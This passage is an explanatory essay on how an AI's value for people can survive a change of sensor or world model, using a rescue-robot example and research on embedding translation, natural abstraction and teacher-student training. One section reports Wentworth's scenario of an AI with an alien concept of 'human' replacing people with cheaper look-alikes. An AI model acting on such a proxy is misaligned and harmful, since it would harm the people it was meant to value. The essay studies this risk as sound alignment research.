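| Manikin and rubble | 5 | 1 |

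The correct pairing has a total squared error of 4² + 0² + 4² = 32. If the robot instead matches the radio's "rubble" to the camera's "person", and the radio's "person" to the camera's "rubble", all three distances agree, so the error is zero. A perfect search would therefore choose this wrong pairing, and the robot would dig for rubble and drive past people.

Even when the correct pairing fits best, it can be hard to find. In one comparison, a standard approximate solver paired only 38% of the classes correctly, while the best possible solution paired them all correctly. Schnaus and colleagues' own solver takes time that grows with the fifth power of the number of classes. For problems with more than ten classes, they picked subsets that the two models arrange similarly, which required knowing the true pairing. They also warn that symmetries can make several pairings equally good, as in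 the corridor, and that some concepts, such as "freedom of speech", may appear in only one modality.

A robot needs to translate individual readings and not just class averages. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, do this for text. Their system, vec2vec, receives codes from two language models for two separate sets of a million passages, with no passage in common, and learns to turn one model's codes into the other's. Three main pressures shape the translation:

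- A second network tries to tell translated codes from genuine ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A code that goes to the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Codes that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Out of 8,192 candidates, the one closest to a passage's translated code was the correct target between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of models. Without the pressure to preserve similarities, the rate for one pair fell from 91% to zero.

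None of these pressures would expose a swap of two clusters that have the same shape and the same relations to everything else. For example, if the translator turned every person into a dummy and every dummy into a person, the result would still look genuine, and translating back would undo the swap.

Vec2vec is also unstable. When Jha and colleagues trained it 15 times on two related language models, 14 runs reached 80% accuracy. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 did. They keep the best of several runs, but an engineer without paired data can't measure accuracy, so they can't tell which runs are good. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, largely removes the instability with a much simpler procedure. It groups each model's codes into about 20 clusters, matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, and fits a rotation to the result. It repeats the clustering and matching 30 times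 and combines the answers. On the same language models, it reaches 96% to 100% accuracy in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes days on a graphics card.

These successes came from matching text with text. When Jha and colleagues translated codes from ordinary language models into the space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions together, accuracy ranged from 0% to 35%, even though the inputs were still text.

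### From text to images

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further and match image models with language models that have never seen an image. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) combines clustering like Dar's with a better search. The researchers measure error as the fraction of captions that the method places ahead of the correct one, averaged over all images. A flawless match would score 0, and random guessing would score about 0.5. The error averaged 0.154 across 21 combinations of models, compared with 0.0006 for CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. In a set of 1,000 captions, about 150 would rank above the correct one on average with the unpaired method, and fewer than one with CLIP.

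The match therefore captures the type of scene and the broad category of object but often loses the details. That might be enough to distinguish a person from a staircase, but perhaps not an injured person from a manikin. But the images and captions don't have to come from the same collection. When the researchers took them from two different datasets, the error rose only to 0.236. This is relevant to a robot whose camera footage and radio recordings come from different disasters.

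Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improve on this by using several models of each kind. They run seven image encoders on the same images and three text encoders on the same texts, pool the results into one image space and one text space, and search for a single map between the two. When they matched encoders one pair at a time, 68 of 105 attempts failed (an error above 0.05). With pooling, none failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. A new image encoder can then be added by running it on the same images as the old ones, without another search between images and text. By analogy, once engineers had matched one radio encoder to the camera, they could add an improved one using radio recordings alone.

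The same method did no better than chance on radiology images with their captions and on molecules with their descriptions, with errors of 0.51 and 0.52. A map of the same simple kind, fitted to known pairs, had errors of 0.15 and 0.06, so a usable translation existed in both cases. The method did not find it because its measure of fit scored the wrong maps better than the right ones, as happened with the invented distances for the manikin, so a longer search would not have helped.

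Results from matching images to captions may not carry over to cameras and radios, because people write captions to describe what an image shows, and a radio echo doesn't describe a camera image in this way. Schnaus and colleagues find that matching works when the two spaces have a similar geometry. This similarity accounts for 69% of the variation in error across pairs of modalities from seven scientific fields, but the usual way to measure it requires paired samples. They acknowledge that nobody can yet reliably tell from unpaired data alone whether a match will succeed.

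As a partial warning signal, Yin and colleagues check whether a map pairs the same images and texts as maps fitted to entirely different encoders. On everyday photographs, this agreement separated good maps from bad ones much better than the measure of fit did. On the radiology and molecule data, agreement was close to its chance level, which made the failure visible. But the threshold doesn't carry over from one dataset to another, and one chosen on one collection of photographs rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another. Agreement might also mislead in the rescue robot's case. If every camera encoder places manikins next to people and every radio encoder places them next to rubble, the maps could all share the same mistake and still agree.

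None of these experiments attached a value function to the translated codes. For a robot that values people, average accuracy matters less than which scenes the map gets wrong. A map that ranks most scenes well but confuses motionless bodies with rubble would have a low average error but could be deadly. A few known pairs can help a great deal. With up to 20 of them, Schnaus and colleagues' method had an error at least 14 times lower than the best of seven rival methods given the same pairs. A few recordings of people, manikins and rubble made with both sensors at once could also rule out the swaps that matter most.

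### When a linear translation exists

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, state a condition for such a translation to exist. They study how an AI could infer people's values from feedback when those people may misunderstand what the AI has done, but the mathematics also applies to a change of world model. They assume that a value function scores a course of events by multiplying the strength of each of its features by a weight and adding the results.

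Let λ be the list of feature strengths in the old model and λ̂ the list in the new one. A linear ontology translation is a fixed matrix Ψ such that Ψλ̂ = λ for every possible course of events, so each old feature is always the same weighted sum of new features. If R is the list of weights on the old features, the weights on the new features are ΨᵀR (the transpose of Ψ applied to R). With these weights, every course of events has the same value in the new model as in the old one. De Blanc's φ is the corresponding map between states.

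For example, suppose the old model has the feature "person", with a weight of 10, and the radio model has the features in the middle columns:

| What is there | Breathing | Small | Small and breathing | Person (old feature) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rabbit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The value can't be translated using only "breathing" and "small". To get the person right, "breathing" must count as 1, and to get the rabbit right, "small" must then count as −1. But this gives the football a "person" strength of −1 and a value of −10, so the robot would make an effort to avoid footballs. If the radio model also has the feature "small and breathing", then "person" equals "breathing" minus "small and breathing" in every row, and the value carries over exactly.

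Lang and Forré add a second condition for when an observer has to infer the features. The same Ψ must also convert the feature strengths the new model infers from an observation into those the old model infers from the same observation. When both conditions hold, the new model can represent every value and piece of feedback that the old one could. With a new sensor, the second condition has the same problem as de Blanc's sensor terms, because a camera frame and a radio echo are not the same observation. Engineers could check this condition only on scenes that both sensors had recorded.

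There is some reason to hope that linear translations are common. Lang and Forré point to sparse autoencoders, tools that map a language model's internal activity linearly onto features people can interpret. But their paper is theoretical and doesn't provide a way to find Ψ between two sensors. And no Ψ exists if the radio model has never learned to distinguish small breathing things from large ones.

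## Would very different sensors lead to the same concept of a human?

The value an AI places on a person can't be translated into a new model that has nothing corresponding to "person". Whether a model trained only on radio would form that concept depends partly on what the world is like. Human bodies might be such a conspicuous pattern that almost any capable learner would pick them out, whatever its senses. Or the concept might come naturally only to creatures that see and think as we do.

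The optimistic view, which alignment researchers call the natural abstraction hypothesis, holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to similar concepts. A capable AI would then have most of our concepts, or others that translate easily into them. Wentworth, one of the hypothesis's main proponents, thinks that even an alien could notice trees.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point to everyday signs that minds converge on the same concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. But Wentworth and Lorell also raise an old worry, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two models can make identical predictions with completely different internal variables. They therefore ask what would guarantee that a concept in one model has a counterpart in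 the other.

### When is a shared concept guaranteed?

Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ can have two useful properties:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
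- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent, as is the case for the temperature of a gas in a closed container. You can estimate the temperature well from any one region of the gas, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one region gives you almost no further information about those in a distant one.

Suppose Bob's variables mediate, which means that they account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. If Alice's variable is redundant, meaning that you can work it out from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, then it is part of what they have in common, so Bob's variables must determine it, however strange his model is. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that Bob's variables are not guaranteed to determine Alice's if hers mediates but isn't redundant. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable,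 and Alice's variable might contain something that X₁ doesn't reveal.

Let X₁ be the rescue robot's camera image and X₂ its radio echo, and let Alice's variable be "a person is here". This variable doesn't mediate, because the person's position and posture also affect both readings. The argument only requires Bob's variables to mediate, but Alice's variable must be redundant, meaning that each sensor alone has to reveal whether a person is there.

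In the open, this is roughly true. Suppose half the scenes contain a person and each sensor alone leaves a 1% chance of error, which is about 0.08 bits of uncertainty. The theorem allows for small errors like this. If Bob's variables mediate exactly, they leave at most 0.16 of the initial 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a person is there.

The guarantee no longer holds when people are buried under rubble, because they make no difference to the camera's images. A model could therefore capture every connection between those images and echoes from the rubble without any variable for the people inside.

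The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observables. A model trained only on camera footage and one trained only on radio recordings have none in common, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It could apply if both models also predicted the input of a microphone that the robot keeps throughout. X₁ might then be the sound in one minute and X₂ the sound in the next. If someone calls for help in both, any model that explains why the two recordings are alike has to represent the caller in some form. The guarantee would again not cover a silent casualty.

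Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that "person" is some function of the new model's variables. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that finding this function is hard work that remains to be done.

### Do separately trained models converge?

The methods for matching without paired data rely on the Platonic representation hypothesis, an empirical claim about neural networks that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and, for each one, compared its ten nearest neighbours in an image model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. The two lists overlapped more than expected by chance, and the overlap was greater for better language models. Huh and colleagues expected it to keep growing as models improved.

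*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more candidates. The overlap between image and language models fell from 13.5% with 1,024 candidates to 0.8% with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models of the same modality kept an overlap of 35% to 62% in large collections. Two models can overlap in a small collection merely because it contains few plausible neighbours. With more candidates, the image model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

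When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video and audio models on up to 100,000 clips. Better language models agreed only slightly more with the video model and no more with the audio model, though the short audio captions may have limited that agreement.

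*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common, and corrects for this by comparing each score with the scores for randomly shuffled pairs. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of two latent spaces lost most of their trend. The correlation between one such measure and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure that compares nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Tests with video gave similar results when the video model was large enough.

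Gröger and colleagues infer that models converge on which things are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues respond that ten neighbours out of about a thousand is about 1% of the collection, so this agreement is coarse too. Both results are compatible with a shared category of "human", but they don't give much reason to expect that its boundary would be the same in two models.

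Whether networks learn the same representation may depend less on their size than on what they learn to ignore. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn to give similar representations to paired inputs. They prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Two photographs of a street would qualify, but two crops of one photograph would not, because they also share the lighting and the viewpoint.

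They tested this on 1,000 video clips. Networks that learned from different frames and captions of each clip shared 6.7% of their ten nearest neighbours. Networks that learned from parts of a single frame or caption shared 3.9%. The overlap expected by chance was 1%.

This helps engineers, because they can choose what a network learns to match. They could train the camera encoder on pairs of views from different positions, and the radio encoder on pairs of echoes from different positions. However, the proof assumes that every observation fully determines the state of the world. An image of rubble doesn't, because it looks the same whether or not someone is underneath.

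In practice, two encoders can share a concept perfectly and still need a fitted map between them, because their coordinates match only up to a rotation. The proof also allows reflections, so this includes the swapped coordinates in the toy example at the start.

In *Platonic Reasoning* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun applied their approach to 14 kinds of data, including brain recordings, wrist motion and simulations of physical systems. They linked an encoder for simulations to a text encoder using ten known pairs, plus a few hundred more to choose the settings. For each simulation, they gave a language model the text descriptions that were closest to it under this link. The language model scored 66.2 on open-ended questions about the simulations, compared with 36.4 with random descriptions and 51.3 for a vision-language model fine-tuned on the same ten pairs.

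All these experiments compare language with something else. People wrote the text, or trained the models that wrote it, so it is already organised around human categories. A network trained only on radio echoes would have to single out people without text that already names them.

### What a sensor cannot reveal

Even an AI with exactly our concept of a person can be unable to tell where the people are. Suppose the robot's only sensor registers mass and warmth. Of the warm, heavy objects in the rubble, one in five is a person and the rest are heated decoys with the same mass and temperature as a human body. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an object is a person:

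P(person | reading) = P(reading | person) × P(person) / [P(reading | person) × P(person) + P(reading | decoy) × P(decoy)]

Since the decoys match people in everything the sensor registers, any reading is equally likely from either. The two likelihoods cancel, leaving P(person), which is 0.2. The table uses invented likelihoods to compare this sensor with one that also detects breathing:

| Evidence | Likelihood if a person | Likelihood if a decoy | Probability of a person |
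|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and heavy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Warm and heavy in ten independent readings | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Warm, heavy and breathing | 0.81 | 0.009 | 0.96 |

Neither more readings from the same sensor nor more intelligence would help the AI tell people from decoys. It might learn that decoys are rare in real disasters and raise its estimate that an object is a person, but it would raise it for decoys and people alike. If it values a person at 10, it will give every warm, heavy object in this example an expected value of 2, even though nothing is wrong with its values or its concept of a human.

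*Platonic Reasoning* contains a general theorem about this limit. Take a fixed encoder for one sensor, such as the robot's camera, and call its code *g*. An encoder for a different sensor, with readings *x*, can reproduce only the part of the code that those readings predict:

b(x) = E[g | x]

As Balestriero and LeCun point out, no number of paired recordings can recover the rest. If the camera's code is 1 for a person and 0 for a decoy, the best prediction from mass and warmth is 0.2 for every object, and the average squared error stays at 0.16 however much data the engineers collect.

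How much this matters depends on which part of the camera's code the value function uses. A robot can't predict the colour of someone's jacket from radio, but it doesn't need the colour to value people. But if its "person" coordinate tracks faces, it would lose the part of the code it needs.

### Could an AI have an alien concept of "human"?

An AI might also be able to distinguish people from decoys but not care about the difference, because its own category includes both. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, discusses a general version of this possibility. He looks for the one belief that best explains why Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about AI than he is, and guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quotes a 2022 list of dangers in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

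If human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's model, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would care about "its own alien conception" of them. Wentworth expects that it would readily replace us with something that fit that conception and took fewer resources. For example, if "human" meant a warm, heavy thing that moves rhythmically, a heated decoy with bellows would fit as well as a person and be easier to maintain.

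Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but he sees only about a 10% to 20% chance that Yudkowsky is right on this point. If natural abstraction mostly works, most human concepts have fairly short translations, and many approaches to alignment become possible again.

Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is less absolute than the passage Wentworth quotes. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap in concepts that concern actions, and least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own mind. For instance, an AI with nothing like effort may have no notion of "easy to understand". He puts human values in this last group. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen concept, even one it already has. Wentworth answered that he doesn't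 expect ordinary training to do this either.

"Human" seems to belong partly to each of these groups. Knowing that a warm body of a certain size is breathing helps predict radio echoes, so a good radio model would probably represent that fact. But better predictions won't settle whether a digital copy of a person is human. One commenter observed that "diamond" is a much clearer natural category than "human", which people themselves disagree about. A rescue robot mostly needs the predictive part of the concept, so natural abstraction would help it more than it would help an AI that must decide what should count as human in the far future.

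Several commenters doubted that a capable AI could lack our concepts, since it could always predict whether a person would call something human. One argued that an AI with no access to our concepts couldn't understand our science books either, so it would have to rediscover science by experiment, which would take long enough for us to unplug it.

Wentworth, playing devil's advocate, imagined an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. It could predict the sounds a person would make in answer to a question without using the concept of a person. Whatever goal we tried to give the AI, it would represent that goal in terms of quantum fields.

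Extending the rescue robot example, another commenter argued that an AI can stay on track by predicting a human's reactions while that human is there to approve or object. When no human can respond, the AI has to rely on an internal stand-in that matched human reactions during training. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal a bad stand-in, because test data usually come from the same source as training data and have the same accidental regularities. The robot's training and test footage would share one such regularity, the camera.

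A sceptic replied that training on vast amounts of English strongly pushes a model to keep a good translation between its concepts and ours. This is plausible for language models, but training a network only on radio echoes creates no such pressure.

The commenters also disagreed about evidence from inside language models. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had extracted features from large models, many of which looked like familiar human concepts. The OpenAI paper's first author warned in the comments against reading too much into this. His team had found a neuron in GPT-2, an early language model, that seemed to stand for "stop". It actually responded to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop", and not to most other uses of the word.

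### Do concepts have to come before values?

If an AI understands its goals in terms of its own concepts, it can't learn the right values until it has the right concepts. Suppose the rescue robot learns by watching a medic in an exercise with ten casualties and ten manikins. The medic stops for every casualty and walks past every manikin. A robot that distinguishes the two can infer that people are worth 10 and manikins nothing.

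A robot whose only relevant concept is "human shape" sees twenty human shapes, ten of them people and ten manikins, and sees the medic stop only for the people. Its best estimate is that each shape is worth 5. If continuing down the corridor is worth 4, it will stop for people and manikins alike, and if continuing is worth 6, it will drive past them all. A thousand more demonstrations would only make it more confident in the 5. The medic behaved consistently, but the robot can't distinguish people from manikins, and no amount of reward data expressed in its present concepts can teach it to.

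However, an AI could know exactly what we mean by "human" and still value something else. One commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes an AI that can predict how humans would judge an outcome from an AI whose goal is good outcomes by human standards. Most powerful AIs would acquire the predictive ability whatever their goals, because it is useful for dealing with people.

The concept of a human also can't always be settled before the question of whom to care about. Rescuers count a casualty whose heart has just stopped as a person partly because they care whether a medic can revive them. A model that learned only to predict echoes has no reason to include that casualty, so its designers would have to teach it to do so, starting from whatever concept of a person the robot already has.

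## How can a new sensor be connected to the concept the AI already has?

Suppose the rescue robot has a good concept of a person, which it learned from camera footage together with the value it places on people. Its engineers now need the radio to activate that concept. Methods differ in which parts of the system they freeze, meaning that further training can't change them. If the engineers freeze the value function, the robot can't lose the value it places on people, but the radio encoder must produce the kind of codes the value function was trained on. The encoder usually learns to do this from paired recordings of the same scenes by both sensors, so how well it works depends heavily on which scenes were recorded.

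### One latent space for two sensors

The change is easiest if the engineers plan for it before the AI learns its task. Silva, Vasco and colleagues (2019), in *Playing Games in the Dark*, trained agents to play games from images and then made them play by sound alone. They did this in three stages:

1. An agent that acts at random records images and sounds together. From these pairs, an image encoder and a sound encoder learn to produce similar codes for the same moment. The researchers then freeze both encoders.
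2. The agent learns to play by reinforcement learning. It receives only images, and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) reads the image encoder's codes.
3. The researchers swap the image encoder for the sound encoder and leave the policy alone.

Each encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes *z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original reading from the code. For an image *x*, training maximises

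L(x) = λ E[log p(x | z)] − β D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the image accurately. In the second, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, and it keeps the image's codes, q(z | x), close to a standard bell curve, p(z). When the encoders receive an image *x* and a sound *y* from the same moment, training maximises

L(x, y) = L(x) + L(y) − α D*(q(z | x) ‖ q(z | y))

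where D* is a symmetrical version of D. The last term penalises any difference between the image's codes and the sound's codes, and α sets how heavily. The constants λ and β weight the other terms.

In the first game, the agent must swing a pendulum upright. The pendulum's tip emits a constant tone, and three microphones register how the tone's loudness and pitch change as the tip moves. After learning from images, the agent scored −2.00 using sound alone, where higher is better. An untrained agent scored −6.30 and one trained directly on sound scored −1.41, so the transferred policy achieved 88% of the improvement that direct training did.

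The second game, Hyperhot, resembles Space Invaders. Enemies and bullets emit tones that four microphones pick up, and the agent has to shoot the enemies and dodge their fire.

| Agent | Games won |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% |
| Trained and tested on sound, without shared codes | 27.3% |
| Trained on images and tested on sound, with shared codes | 36.1% |
| Trained and tested on images, with shared codes | 43.2% |
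| Trained and tested on images, without shared codes | 75.0% |

The transferred agent did at least as well as the agent trained on sound, whose results varied widely between runs. It won less than half as often as the best image agent, but most of that gap came from using the shared codes, which lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points even when the agent still used images. Switching to sound lowered it by only another 7.

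A likely reason is that the encoders learned to rebuild images and sounds before the agent had received any reward. A bullet covers few pixels, so an encoder can rebuild the picture quite well without recording where the bullet is. A rescue robot's encoder could record the slabs in detail and leave out a hand between them. The agent also collected its 32,000 pairs by playing at random. Random play seldom wins, so the pairs probably include few scenes from late in a winning game. A robot that gathered its pairs by wandering would mostly record rubble.

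### Fitting a new encoder to an old value function

The rescue robot learned its values before it had a radio, so its engineers have to fit the radio to an existing latent space. *LCLA* (2026) describes this arrangement for agents that navigate by sight and verbal instructions. A new visual adapter learns to reproduce an expert controller's codes, while the part that turns codes into actions stays frozen.

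The adapter's codes will never be perfect, so it matters how strongly the frozen part reacts to errors. For this controller, shifting a code by some distance changes the action by at most 0.77 times that distance. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's codes, the agent succeeded every time at a noise level of 1, 88% of the time at 2, and 75.5% of the time at 3.

A value function can be much more sensitive. In the toy example at the start, the value was ten times the first coordinate, so an error of 0.1 in that coordinate changes the value by 1. Random errors tend to cancel out over several readings. But a radio encoder that gives every motionless person a code close to that of rubble makes the same mistake each time, and a test that adds random noise wouldn't show how the robot responds to that mistake.

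If the radio already has its own encoder, the engineers can freeze both encoders and fit only a map between them, as Ricciardi and colleagues did for their driving agents. Ricciardi and colleagues also tested a bigger change than a new background colour. They joined an encoder trained on a more distant view of the track to a controller trained on the usual view. The combination scored 152 without a map and 714 with one. Replacing a camera with a radio would be a much bigger change than this.

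A third option is to let the old network change while it learns to use the new sensor, though it may then forget what it knew. *Multisensory Continual Learning* (2026) adds a force sensor to a robot policy that had learned from vision, and keeps mixing in examples from the original training. The robot got better at tasks that depend on contact, and did as well as before or better on its old ones. This method requires the original data, so engineers who had received only the finished rescue robot, without its footage and rewards, couldn't use it to protect the value the robot places on people.

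### Matching scenes by their rewards

Instead of asking whether a camera image and a radio echo show the same thing, engineers could ask whether they call for the same behaviour. Deng and Hanna (2026), in *BIFROST*, do this for robots that train in simulation and then work in the real world. They measure the distance between a state s₁ in one setting and a state s₂ in the other as

d(s₁, s₂) = maxₐ { |R₁(s₁, a) − R₂(s₂, a)| + γ W(P₁, P₂) }

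Two states are close if every action *a* earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to next states that are also close. R₁ and R₂ are the rewards, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the next states. W is the smallest average distance between next states when one set is paired off with the other, measured by *d* itself. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, established the mathematical properties of this distance. The most useful one here is a guarantee about value:

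|V₁(s₁) − V₂(s₂)| ≤ d(s₁, s₂)

where V₁ and V₂ are the expected future rewards if the agent acts as well as possible. Suppose that the rewards in matching camera and radio scenes never differ by more than 0.1, that matching scenes always lead to matching scenes, and that γ is 0.9. Then the distance is at most 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1. A person worth 9 on camera is worth at least 8 on the radio, and the robot still turns aside from a corridor worth 4.

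Deng and Hanna train one encoder on paired recordings from simulation and a real robot, so that scenes with similar rewards and consequences get similar codes. To get the pairs, they replay the real robot's actions in a simulator that starts from the same position. They then freeze the encoder and train a policy on its codes in simulation. The policies worked on real manipulation tasks without further training, but both settings used cameras. The encoder only approximates the distance in the formula, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

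This method suits the rescue robot because the encoder needn't preserve a face if the face makes no difference to reward. But it can discard distinctions that matter later. If the exercises included no manikins, the rewards wouldn't train the encoder to distinguish manikins from people. The method also needs rewards for the radio recordings, so someone has to know where the people were.

Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, go further and train policies whose only inputs are past rewards and actions. Because these policies don't use sensor readings, they can move to an environment with completely different observations. The team transferred them between versions of simple control and driving tasks, and to a simulated household robot. Such a policy would be no use under rubble, where nobody rewards the robot for getting closer to a casualty. It might help in a training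 exercise, since Byrd and colleagues also use the reward-based policy to guide the training of one that reads the new observations.

### A camera model as the radio's teacher

Zhang and colleagues trained their radar network on labels from a camera model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) had already used this method to build RF-Pose, which they describe in *Through-Wall Human Pose Estimation Using Radio Signals*. The camera model is called the teacher and the radio model the student, and only the student changes during training.

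The training data came from more than 50 hours of synchronised recordings in 50 environments. In scenes visible to a camera, the student was almost as accurate as its teacher. It also followed people behind walls, although it had never trained on such scenes. According to DSIAC's *MIT’s Artificial Intelligence System Can Detect People, Postures and Movements Through Walls*, a page from a US defence information centre, the system could also identify a person from a line-up of 100 people 83% of the time.

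This result is encouraging because the robot's engineers would also have to train the radio where the camera works and use it where the camera doesn't. The method works through walls because the signal passes through them and reflects off the body behind. But an echo from under several layers of broken concrete may be much less like the training data than an echo from the next room.

More recent systems use the same arrangement. *Teaching Foundation Models to Read mmWave* (2026) trains a radar encoder to predict body poses, then removes the part that outputs the pose and connects the encoder to a language model. The researchers tested it on 17.9 hours of recordings from 23 people in seven indoor environments, but 23 people can't represent everyone a rescue robot might meet. If a condition that changes someone's echo affects 2% of the population, a random group of 23 has a 63% chance (0.98²³)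 of including nobody with it. Volunteers are also unlikely to include small children, so the encoder might give a child's small, fast-breathing chest a code closer to a rabbit's than to an adult's.

Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the need for new recordings. Once they have some pairs of poses and echoes, they train a network to generate an artificial echo for any pose. Adding these echoes to the training data cut the errors of four pose estimators by 6.8% to 11.2%. They can also take poses from existing image collections that have no radar data and generate the missing echoes. This could add many unusual postures, but the generator's only inputs are a pose and random noise. It can't account for a slab on top of the person, so the engineers would still have to record echoes through rubble.

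### When the student inherits the teacher's mistakes

A radio model taught by a camera model may miss the same people the camera model misses. For example, if the camera model mislabels 50 of 1,000 recordings of people as rubble, the radio model may also label those 50 as rubble. Whether it does depends on what the radio can detect.

| Whom the camera model misses | Can the radio tell them apart from the others? | Probability of a person that the radio model learns for them | Value |
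|---|---|---|---|
| 50 people covered in dust | No | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| 50 people curled up | Yes | 0 | 0 |

Dust doesn't affect the echo in this example, so the radio model can't learn which 50 people the camera model missed. It learns that this kind of echo comes from a person 95% of the time and applies that to the dusty people too, which makes it better than the camera model at detecting them. But if the camera model misses people who are curled up, the radio model can detect that posture and learns to treat it as a sign that nobody is there. More data of the same kind would lead it to make this mistake more consistently.

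An experiment with a less unusual sensor, the event camera, shows both effects. An event camera reports only changes in brightness at each pixel. In *REALM*, Polizzi, Lindell and Kelly (2026) trained an encoder for event cameras to reproduce the codes of an image model called DUNE. They froze DUNE's original weights and added about ten million trainable ones. They then took output layers trained only on ordinary images and used them, unchanged, to read the event camera's codes.

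One of these layers estimates how far away things are. By day, for objects within 20 metres, DUNE's average error with ordinary images was 1.76 metres, and the student's with event data was 2.42. On three night drives, the student was more accurate than its teacher, with errors of 2.51, 2.31 and 2.15 metres against 3.10, 3.46 and 3.37. The researchers had chosen training scenes without much darkness or blur, so the student learned from labels made in good conditions and could still apply what it had learned in the dark. Engineers could do the same for the robot by training its radio only on scenes in which the camera model is reliable.

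Another output layer labels each part of a street scene. Its score is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, as a percentage of the area that either covers.

| Class | DUNE with ordinary images | Student with event data |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| Car | 86.9 | 78.4 |
| Person | 53.0 | 32.7 |
| Average of all 11 classes | 67.6 | 55.4 |

Changing the sensor lowered the score for roads by 5% and the score for people by 38%. When the output layer was trained, errors on people had counted five times as much as errors on sky. But this weighting didn't apply when the student learned to match DUNE's codes, and people take up little of a street scene. Engineers who use this method for a rescue robot could give the parts of the image that show people more weight at that stage too, and they should report the error for people separately.

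Polizzi and colleagues also had to handle areas where the new sensor registers nothing. A still background often produces no events, but DUNE has a code for it anyway. When they trained the student to match DUNE everywhere, the student began to invent background that it couldn't detect. They got better results by scoring the student only near events at first and widening the area later.

The rescue robot has the opposite problem, because its old sensor, the camera, is the one that misses people. Suppose a volunteer lies under a slab during an exercise while both sensors record. The camera model labels the scene as rubble, and the radio detects breathing. If the engineers train on this pair, they teach the radio model that breathing under a slab is rubble, which is worse than having no recording. They should leave out the camera model's label whenever something blocks the camera's view. The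 organisers of the exercise know where the volunteers are, so they can supply the right label.

Some of the teacher's labels may depend on cues that the radio can't detect, such as a distressed face. If the camera model rates the urgency of casualties by their expressions, the radio model will give the same average rating to everyone who is lying and breathing the same way. Similarly, an AI that sensed only mass and warmth gave people and decoys the same probability. To do better, the radio model would need a different sign of distress, such as fast breathing, but a teacher that rates urgency only from faces wouldn't label a casualty with fast breathing and a calm face as urgent.

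### Learning which recordings belong together

A radio can learn from pairs without any labels. In contrastive training, the encoders receive a batch of paired recordings and learn to tell which echo belongs to which image. If aᵢ is the code of image *i* and bⱼ the code of echo *j*, the loss for image *i* is

−log [ exp(sim(aᵢ, bᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(aᵢ, bⱼ) / τ) ]

Here sim measures how similar two codes are, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose a batch has three image-echo pairs and τ is 0.1. If an image's similarity is 0.9 to its own echo and 0.1 to the other two, the loss is about 0.0007. If all three echoes are equally similar to it, the loss is log 3, or about 1.1. Training therefore pulls the codes of matching recordings together and pushes the others apart.

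Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove what the encoders learn from this. They divide the hidden causes of a pair of recordings into three groups:

- **Content** is identical for both sensors, such as the position of a body.
- **Style** affects both sensors but can differ between them.
- **Modality-specific causes** affect only one sensor, such as the colour of a jacket or a heartbeat too faint to see.

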